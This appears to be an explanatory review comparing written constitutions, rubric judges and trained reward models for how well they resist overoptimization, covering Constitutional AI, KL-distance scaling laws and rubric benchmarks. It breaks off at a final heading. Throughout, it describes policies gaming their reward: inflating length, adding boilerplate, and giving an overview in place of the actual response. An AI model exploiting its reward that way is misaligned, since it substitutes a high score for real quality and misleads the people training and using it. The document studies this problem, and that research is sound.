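# Do written constitutions withstand optimization better than trained reward models?

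## What is being compared, and how resistance to search is measured

In post-training, developers turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests well. No program can check whether a condolence letter, an explanation of a tax rule, or a refusal to help with a burglary is right, so developers need another automatic way to grade such answers. They call the grade the reward and the model being graded the policy.

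Developers produce a reward in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a neural network to their choices. This network, the trained reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its input includes no statement of what a good response is. In the other approach, developers write a constitution, a general set of principles meant to apply to every prompt, and a second language model, the judge, reads it to grade responses.

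Both rewards are proxies for a quality that nobody can measure at the scale of training, and both are sometimes wrong. A procedure that searches for high scores will also find responses that score higher than they should. The simplest such procedure is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With enough of either kind of optimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

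Whether overoptimization sets in later for a written constitution than for a trained reward model depends on what the two rewards are and on how to measure how far a search can go before quality starts to fall. The two rewards overlap more than their names suggest.

### From preference labels to a number

The usual recipe for a trained reward model rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₀, with r(x, y) for the network's score:

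P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. The loss, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, and most other work in the field write it, is the average over all labelled pairs of

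−log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) )

The loss on a pair is log 2, about 0.69, when the network gives both responses the same score. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so raw scores from two reward models can't be compared without a common scale. The loss also does not depend on why the preferred answers won. If longer answers tended to win in the data, the network can learn to use length as a feature, and length will keep raising the scores of answers far longer than any the labellers saw.

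### From a principle to a number

A judge has no score built into it. What a language model produces is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the commonest way to get a grade out of it uses exactly that. The developer puts the conversation, a principle and two responses marked A and B into the prompt, and arranges the ending so that the next token has to be one of the two letters. If the model's log probabilities for the letters are ℓ(A) and ℓ(B), rescaling them to sum to one gives

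P(A) = e^ℓ(A) / ( e^ℓ(A) + e^ℓ(B) )

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the example of a result of 0.6 for A, which indicates a mild preference. The formula is again the Bradley–Terry model's, P(A) = σ( ℓ(A) − ℓ(B) ), but here ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) need not have been fitted to preference labels. The order of the options can affect the verdict, so Sun and colleagues ask twice, with the responses swapped, and average the results.

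Other judges grade one response at a time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) introduced direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which the judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and the policy receives that score directly as its reward.

Both the wording of a principle and the way it was chosen matter. In a preliminary experiment in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o wrote principles and graded responses by them, and the researchers kept only the principles whose grades agreed with the known right answers. Principles that a judge wrote for itself barely helped. The filtered ones raised accuracy on a hard set of chat comparisons from 75.9% to 77.8% for one judge and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. But the filter needs labelled answers, so the filtered principles depend on labelled data, which complicates any comparison between "written principles"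 and "preference labels".

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-known use of a constitution is Anthropic's, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described. It runs as follows.

1. Start from a model that RLHF has made helpful and nothing else. It will comply with most requests, harmful ones included.
2. Give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. There were 182,831 of these; crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a language model generated the rest.
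3. After each answer, append an instruction asking the model to criticise what it just wrote, and then another asking it to rewrite the answer accordingly. Each pair of instructions is one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and the cycle runs four times per prompt. In the paper's example the first answer names an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the revision advises against doing it.
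4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
5. Have this new model write two responses to each harmful prompt. Present them to a separate judge as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 further principles. One of these asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's normalised probabilities become the label.
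6. Pool these 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons about harm with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness, and fit an ordinary reward model (a "preference model", in Anthropic's term) to the lot.
7. Run reinforcement learning on the policy against that reward model.

Because of step 6, Constitutional AI offers evidence about trained reward models. Reinforcement learning does not use the constitution directly. The policy receives a score from a network whose only input is a prompt and a response. This network is a trained reward model like any other, except that a judge produced some of its labels. Sun and colleagues also observe that this line of work uses principles to generate synthetic preferences, and that the scores that follow are not conditioned on any of them.

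Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long became overly harsh in answering harmful prompts or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". These policies were trained against a reward model distilled from the judge's labels, so the result doesn't show whether a judge given the principles directly would have kept rewarding the boilerplate. For training the reward model, labels that kept the judge's uncertainty worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it usually settled on one option and gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave extreme responses until the researchers restricted every label to between 40% and 60%. Using all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using a single one. These are mostly qualitative observations made while tuning a pipeline, so they deserve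 moderate weight.

In the headline result, crowdworkers found the constitutional policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. These crowdworkers had been told to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones. The human labels used to train the rival policies were collected earlier, without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think the rival reward model probably learned to reward evasion as a result. The two sets of policies therefore differed in the standard they were trained to meet as well as in the form that standard took, and the evaluation used the newer standard.

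### The range between the two

If a distilled reward model counts as constitutional, then constitutions and reward models are two ends of a range, and most real systems fall between them. On this range from labels to text, the next type after the distilled model is the instructable reward model, a trained network that takes written principles as part of its input. SALMON's is an early example. *RewardAnything* (2025) formally defines the task as learning a function S(P, Q, X) that gives a numerical score to a response X to a prompt Q under a principle P, and that still works for principles absent from its training. A prompted judge needs no reward training. A rubric judge checks a list of criteria, often written for one prompt, and adds up the weighted results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as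 the same object at two levels of detail, with the constitution stating in advance which qualities matter and the rubric stating what they mean for a particular prompt. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reward | What it takes in when it scores | What developers fitted it to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | Prompt, response | Human preference labels | Standard RLHF |
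| Distilled preference model | Prompt, response | Labels from a judge that read principles | Constitutional AI |
| Instructable reward model | Prompt, response, principles | Preference labels paired with principles | SALMON |
| Prompted judge | Prompt, response, instructions | Nothing beyond its general training | Direct RLAIF |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, response, list of criteria | Often nothing further | Methods in Shan and Shao's survey |
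| Reasoning judge | As for other judges, plus its own reasoning | Varies | "Thinking" judges, described below |

Some scorers don't fit neatly into one row of the table. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies language models that judge which of two stories is better, either immediately ("Answer-Only") or after reasoning ("Thinking"). Because these judges write out their verdicts, they resemble the text end of the range. But both kinds were trained on tens of thousands of preference labels, and training raised a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge's agreement with the reference labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. Results about such judges therefore provide little evidence about constitutions. Scorers can differ in three separate ways: whether the written standard is present when the score is computed, whether the scorer was fitted to preference labels,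 and whether it reasons in writing. If an experiment changes all three together, we cannot tell which one mattered.

The first property may matter because a distilled reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote early on. As the policy improves, its responses look less like that training data, a problem the survey of post-training calls "staleness". A judge consulted afresh at every step doesn't depend on those early responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, direct RLAIF outperformed the version that first distilled the judge's preferences into a reward model. This result supports the staleness explanation but doesn't prove it, because the direct version also replaced pairwise preferences with scores out of ten.

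### Standing in for the truth

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring the quality of the selected responses at every level of search, and having people judge them all is far too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy alone and measured how the gold reward changed during optimization.

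In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, it ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it ranked highest an answer about a tornado and its whirling debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Gao and colleagues point out that single prompts are noisy, and the gold reward for this one recovered when the answer was chosen from even more responses. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward smoothly rises, flattens and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

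They also offered an account of why. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, and the share of each extra proxy point that is real equals

Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, half of every gain is real, so under this model gold reward can never fall. The observed fall needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses leaving the region covered by the proxy's training data. A judge applying a constitution is also noisy, so gains will be smaller than its scores suggest. The case for written principles therefore has to rest mainly on how they handle responses far from the training data.

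### How far a search has gone

Search pressure needs a unit. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the optimized distribution of responses π and the original one π₀. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

The distance is measured in units called nats. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 1 if every response that the new policy writes is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before.

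For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The expression above comes from treating each response's rank under the proxy as a uniform draw u between 0 and 1. A single draw has density 1, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the distance is the average of the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) over the distribution of the highest draw. Ten samples give a distance of 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10.0. Because distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, best-of-n studies need very large values of n to see a decline.

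The formula is only an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most output the better one every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long free-text responses, where two samples are rarely identical, as long as n is not too large.

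The formula's derivation also assumes that no two responses tie. This suits a trained reward model, which scores to many decimal places, but fits poorly with a judge that marks out of ten. Suppose one response in twenty earns full marks. Past a certain n, the procedure can only pick at random among the tens, so the distance never exceeds log 20, about 3.0 nats. The formula reaches that value at an n of about 53. If this judge's gold reward is plotted up to n = 10,000, the curve will flatten and stay flat because the search can't select among responses that share the top score. This could be mistaken for robustness in the judge.

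### Two curves and an invented example

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows simple curves when one plots it against the square root of the KL distance, d = √KL. With R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a measures how much real quality improves early in the search, and b measures how quickly further search erodes that gain. The paper suggests that noise makes a smaller than the proxy's own slope and that b reflects failures far from the training data. The best-of-n form was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the origin.

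An example with invented coefficients shows how one reward could withstand search better than another. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Both rewards have a = 1, but b is 0.25 for the weaker one and 0.20 for the sturdier one. The weaker reward peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 150. The sturdier one peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400.

| n | d | Gold gain, b = 0.25 | Gold gain, b = 0.20 |
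|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

*Invented coefficients, for illustration only.*

Cutting b by a fifth lets the search run more than nine times as many samples before quality starts to fall. But the curves are very flat near their peaks. Between 100 and 1,400 samples, quality under the weaker reward falls by 0.06, which a modest evaluation set could easily miss. An experiment that stops at n = 100 would show one reward somewhat better than the other and neither in decline, so it could not show which declines first.

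Under the reinforcement-learning form, the peak lies at d = e^(a/b − 1), so it is more sensitive to changes in b. Using invented numbers again, with a = 1, the peak is at d = 2.7 when b = 0.5 and at d = 4.5 when b = 0.4. Cutting b by a fifth moves this peak out by about two thirds, compared with a quarter for best-of-n. A difference between two rewards that is barely visible in best-of-n could therefore be obvious in training.

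### What the baseline established

The study by Gao and colleagues remains the reference point for trained reward models, and several of its findings constrain any comparison. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, in a smooth trend. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Repeating data was much less effective than adding new data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693). Policy size made surprisingly little difference, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at nearly the same KL distance. Penalizing KL distance during reinforcement learning acted like early stopping and did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and KL distance, although the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their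 settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and this drift still adds to the distance. So KL distance can order the stages of one procedure, but a peak at 6 nats under best-of-n and a peak at 20 nats under reinforcement learning do not show that the second reward withstood more optimization. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward makes the two procedures look much more alike.

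Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have brought the design up to date, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. They wanted to know how the attainable peak depends on M, the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy. In their theoretical model the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

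where K is the KL distance the search may spend, s is the spread of gold rewards across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The minimum means that a search can spend only as much distance as the labels support, and beyond that point extra search buys nothing. It also means that labels pay off slowly. Under a pure √(log M) law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The measured peaks fitted well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with clean labels). For that proxy, though, plain log M fitted almost equally well at 0.990, so what the experiment really establishes is very slow growth, and the exact form less so. Nobody trained a policy in this study either; all the responses came from one fixed model.

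Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models strong enough to do it. Their method has held up better than their coefficients, which were fitted to GPT-3-era systems and are a poor guide to how current ones behave under heavy optimization.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The obvious experiment would plot gold reward against the amount of search for both a constitution and a trained reward model. The baseline results already show what would spoil this comparison.

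The judge and the reward model should start from the same pretrained network. Larger size alone lowers b, so a frontier model reading principles will probably withstand more optimization than a small reward model for reasons unrelated to the principles. The data should match too, which is difficult because the reward model trains on M labelled comparisons while the judge is given a page of text. If the page's writers tuned it on labelled examples, the reward model should get those examples as well. The labels and the page should also express the same standard, or the experiment will repeat the problem with evasiveness in Constitutional AI.

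The search procedure has to be identical, with the same policy, prompts and training settings, and it has to run well past the peak of at least one reward. If a judge gives coarse scores, the estimate of KL distance has to account for ties. Compute should also be matched, because a judge that writes a page of reasoning per verdict uses far more than a network that outputs one number, and the developer could have used the difference for a larger reward model. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to meet. Their Thinking and Answer-Only judges share a model family and have matching sizes, but were trained by different methods, so they claim only to compare two practical pipelines, not to isolate the effect of reasoning.

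The choice of gold reward is the most delicate condition, because a gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it measures the gap between proxy and gold but not any gap between gold and human intent. A riddle in their paper shows the second kind of gap. At n = 30,000 the proxy selected an answer about a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water in, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the sponge answer. Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had collected more votes. It agreed with held-out votes on human-written stories 79% of the time, but they stress that this does not establish how reliable it is on stories written by an optimized policy.

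Errors in the gold reward are more worrying when they favour one method than when they hurt both equally, because they bias the comparison rather than just adding noise. In the standard design, the proxies learn from the gold model's labels, and both are trained reward models of the same kind. If a judge with a constitution is added to that design, every disagreement between the constitution and the gold model counts against the judge, even when the constitution is right. If the gold reward is instead a large language model reading the same constitution, the bias favours the judge. Using two gold rewards of different kinds, with human ratings at a few points along the curve, would at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice of gold reward. Raychev and colleagues tried a limited version of this, with a different learned judge as the reference, and the result was inconclusive overall.

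## The case for written principles

Gao and colleagues traced most of the fall in gold reward to responses far from the proxy's training data. Advocates of written principles expect a judge that reads a text to make fewer errors on such responses, for three independent reasons. The text states a standard that labels only imply, the judge has already learned what the words mean, and a list of criteria keeps apart qualities that a single score merges. Advocates also say that people can read and correct a text more easily than a network's weights. That would make the reward easier to maintain, but it could still fail early under search.

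### A stated standard and an inferred one

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't account for why a response won, and *RewardAnything* points out that many public preference datasets don't document the criteria their annotators used. The choices alone often fit several possible criteria equally well.

Suppose a reward model scores responses as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length, and in every labelled pair the preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The difference in scores is then w₁ + w₂ for every pair. The training loss depends only on that sum, so a model with all its weight on accuracy fits the labels exactly as well as one with all its weight on length. The two models differ once a policy is optimized against them, because a policy can add length far more easily than accuracy. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, but one sentence telling a judge to put correctness before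 length would. Real labels are less uniform and carry some information about which weighting is right, but they leave the same kind of problem.

RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, comes close to testing this. In its hard pairs, the correct response is concise and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. *RewardAnything* gave every scorer a principle that put factual correctness ahead of style and length.

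| Scorer | Type | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Trained reward model | 89.3% | 52.6% |
| Nemotron-Reward, 340B | Trained reward model | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge that reasons first | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained to follow principles, reasons first | 89.4% | 84.4% |

Skywork's accuracy drops by 37 points between the easy and the hard pairs, to little better than guessing. Qwen3-8B, which had no reward training, loses two points. This is what the argument predicts, though the stated standard probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 had the same principle in its prompt and still lost 16 points, so Qwen3-8B's written reasoning may partly explain its smaller drop. The trained reward models had never learned to use an instruction in their input, so the principle may not have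 helped them. The pairs were also fixed, and nobody was searching for responses that would fool the scorer, so the figures measure static accuracy.

### What the words already mean

The second argument is that a language model can recognise condescension in a kind of response that no labeller ever saw, because it was pretrained on a vast range of texts that use words like "concise" and "condescending". A trained reward model usually starts from a pretrained network too, so it contains the same knowledge. The argument therefore holds only if a written principle draws on this knowledge better than fitting to labels does.

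One result from *RewardAnything* supports that. The paper introduces a benchmark, RABench, that tests how well scorers apply principles they have not seen before. The researchers wrote 200 principles about logic, content, structure, style and tone, and kept 50 of them out of training. Ten language models wrote responses that tried to follow each held-out principle, four frontier models ranked the responses, and two people checked each consensus ranking. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% with no reward training, but 62.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate correct rankings under the other 150 principles. They think it had memorised its training data. Reinforcement learning on the same data raised the score to 81.9%, so the drop came from the training method rather than from training in general.

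Three trained reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4% on RABench. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four models that had produced the rankings. The researchers' own model fell from 81.9% to 67.4% when they removed the principles from both training and testing. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right ranking in RABench depends on the principle, so any scorer that can't see the principle will lose accuracy.

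RABench also doesn't test resistance to search. It applies new principles to ordinary responses, whereas a test of resistance would apply a familiar principle to strange responses that a policy found by optimizing against the judge. The paper does include one training run, in which Qwen3-8B learned from 2,000 safety prompts with the RewardAnything model as its only source of reward. The principle was to refuse gently and offer an alternative. The resulting policy did this more often than one trained in the same way against Skywork, and GPT-4.1 preferred its writing. But Skywork received no information that gentle refusals were wanted. The run shows that a principle can redirect training with little effort, but it compares only the final quality of the two policies.

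*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares a detailed constitution with a very short one. The detailed one targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, with four principles for each. The short one consisted only of an instruction to favour whatever is best for humanity. A language model labelled response pairs under each constitution, and the researchers fitted a 175-billion-parameter preference model to each set of labels. They tested both preference models on questions with one risky and one harmless answer. The model fitted to the short constitution's labels was only slightly weaker at rejecting the five traits. It also detected ordinary harmful content better than a preference model fitted to human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. "Best for humanity" is too short to contain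 that much guidance, so most of it must have come from the labelling model's earlier training.

They then trained a policy against the general preference model. Crowdworkers judged it almost as helpful and harmless as a policy whose constitution addressed harm directly. The ratings covered different stages of training, so they provide more evidence than a static test would. But the reward came from a distilled preference model, as in the original Constitutional AI, so any robustness the ratings show is that of a trained reward model. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

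Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on what the model already knows has a drawback, because a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model will fill in the meaning of a vague phrase from its training data. This may favour viewpoints that are common in that data, in ways that are hard to detect before deployment.

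### Keeping the criteria apart

A trained reward model combines accuracy, tone, completeness and safety into one number, so very different responses can receive the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this compression in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. In their account, easily measured traits such as length, deference and tidy formatting survive it best. Optimization then pushes the policy toward those traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

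A rubric judge answers a separate question for each criterion. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The criteria are judged separately, but the policy still receives a single number. Under search, separate judging should limit how much each trait can add to the score. Once a response meets the criterion "is clearly organised", a tenth heading adds nothing, and the policy can raise its score only by meeting a criterion that it has so far failed. The Bradley–Terry loss does not impose such a limit on a trained reward model.

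*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether separate criteria help judges on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. In many pairs, the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Three trained reward models scored between 47% and 50%, about the level of guessing. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge without a rubric, scored only 40.2%. Judges that first wrote a rubric and then applied it reached about 58%, and rubrics written by people raised accuracy by a further 27 points. The low scores partly reflect the choice of misleading pairs. Even so, prompting a model to judge gave no advantage over the reward models here unless it had criteria, and better criteria made it more accurate.

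*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to training. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters used responses of varying quality to list the ways a response could fail, and weighted each item. The same model then scored pairs of responses item by item, averaging 25 scores for each. Where a program could check an item exactly, the program's result also counted toward the score. The researchers used the resulting preferences to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. They repeated the training with preferences from two trained reward models, and again with preferences from the 72-billion-parameter model given a nearly identical prompt but no checklist.

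| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

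*The first three benchmarks test detailed instructions and the last two general requests. FollowBench is the share of cases in which a response met every constraint; AlpacaEval is adjusted for length.*

Only the checklist improved on the starting policy on all five benchmarks. The paper's title still overstates the result, because the Skywork reward model did better on both general benchmarks, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. The checklist and the reward models also differ in both the form of the reward and the size of the scorer, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The two judge rows are more informative because the same model graded in both. When it graded without the checklist, training made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. Part of the checklist's advantage came from the checking programs, but the checklist still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

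In one example, the judge graded translations of a greeting into Spanish. Without the checklist of separate questions, it gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments from several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

These results measure final quality under light optimization pressure, because the policy learned from fixed pairs and could not search against the checklist. An exploit still appeared in early experiments, where policies sometimes gave a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

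The study also suggests that static tests can be a poor guide to how well a scorer works in training. On RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer picks the better of two responses, Skywork scored 98.1% on reasoning and 93.0% on safety, while the checklists scored 88.5% and 71.4%. Yet training with Skywork produced worse results than training with the checklists on three of the five training benchmarks.

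### Why accuracy among the best responses matters most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, offer a reason why accuracy and usefulness can come apart. They consider the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach. It multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller β means a harder search. Suppose that the proxy and gold rewards are both ranks between 0 and 1, and let g(u) be the gold rank of a response that the proxy places at u. The policy's average gold rank is then

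∫₀¹ g(u)·e^(u/β) du / ( β·(e^(1/β) − 1) )

The KL distance depends only on β, so it is the same for any two proxies with the same β. The factor e^(u/β) rises steeply with u, so errors at high u have far more influence than errors at low u.

It matters which responses a proxy misorders. One faulty proxy might order the better half of all responses perfectly and reverse the order of the worse half, while another does the opposite. Each would get 75% of random pairs right, so a test of pairwise accuracy could not tell them apart.

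| KL distance (nats) | Perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

*Average gold rank, calculated from the formula with β = 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The starting policy averages 0.50.*

Errors in scoring the worse half of responses do almost no harm, but errors in the better half make true quality rise and then fall, the familiar pattern of overoptimization. This result doesn't favour text over trained networks, since a reward model that ranked the best responses well would do equally well. It also assumes that the proxy's score depends only on true quality, so that equally good responses score the same. A proxy that over-rewards length breaks this assumption, and search exploits such errors.

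The policy being trained rarely writes excellent responses to learn from, so they have to come from stronger models. A reward model fitted to these responses may learn to recognise the stronger models' style. A rubric can avoid this by recording only what made one response better than another.

*Chasing the Tail* turns this into a procedure. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone, which is used to score a pool of strong responses. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds criteria that separate them, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 points out of 20. The criteria in the revised rubric included whether the response called for urgent imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

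For medical questions, the researchers also trained policies against ordinary reward models, using preference labels from GPT-4.1.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, fitted to the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, fitted to those plus stronger models' responses | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined on four diverse pairs of excellent responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

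*Win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.*

Unrefined rubrics lost to both reward models on win rate, but refined rubrics beat them, so the form of the reward did not decide the outcome. The refined rubrics' lead is hard to interpret because the reward models had 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, checked responses against the rubrics. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favor a policy trained on rubrics.

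Refining the rubrics on the same diverse pairs raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses from 40.3% to 47.9%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures are not worse than guessing, but they leave much room for improvement on strong responses, the region the theorem singles out.

The researchers then extended training in medicine and finance, which increased the optimization pressure on the rubrics. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates peaked early and fell quickly. With repeatedly refined rubrics, win rates declined only late in the run. The content of a rubric therefore affects when overoptimization starts. The extended runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so whether a trained reward model would have failed sooner remains open.

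### What laboratories do

Anthropic has kept using constitutions since the 2022 method. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the current text plays "a crucial role in our training process", and Anthropic treats the text as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. Anthropic also says that it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to generate synthetic data, including rankings of possible responses. Reward models are usually trained on such rankings, so this description is compatible with either a reward model distilled from the constitution or a judge that reads the constitution directly.

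DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further and dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy itself now grades responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. The report claims "highly robust scoring" but doesn't compare this method with a scalar reward model. It says more specifically that scalar reward models need extensive human annotation, while the new method needs only a small, varied set. Needing less annotation would be a good reason to switch even if both rewards broke down under the same amount of optimization.

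Other developers have moved in the same direction. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 uses a rubric to compare its own responses in pairs, and that Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and then runs a tournament between candidates. Shan and Shao also cite GLM-5 and Qwen3, and note that developers often document these practices only partly. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no information in the DeepSeek-V4 report or the two Kimi reports on whether the judges' scores are calibrated, for example, whether about 80% of the responses scored at 0.8 are correct.

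## The case that written principles share the same weaknesses

Critics of written principles can accept that a page of text states a standard more clearly than a set of labels does. They object that a neural network has to apply the page to each response to produce a score, and that it makes errors in doing so, as a trained reward model does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes this point about learned judges in general. Adding one to a reward will catch a lot of obvious cheating, but the judge then becomes part of what the policy maximizes, and it may generalize wrongly.

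### The judge supplies the rule

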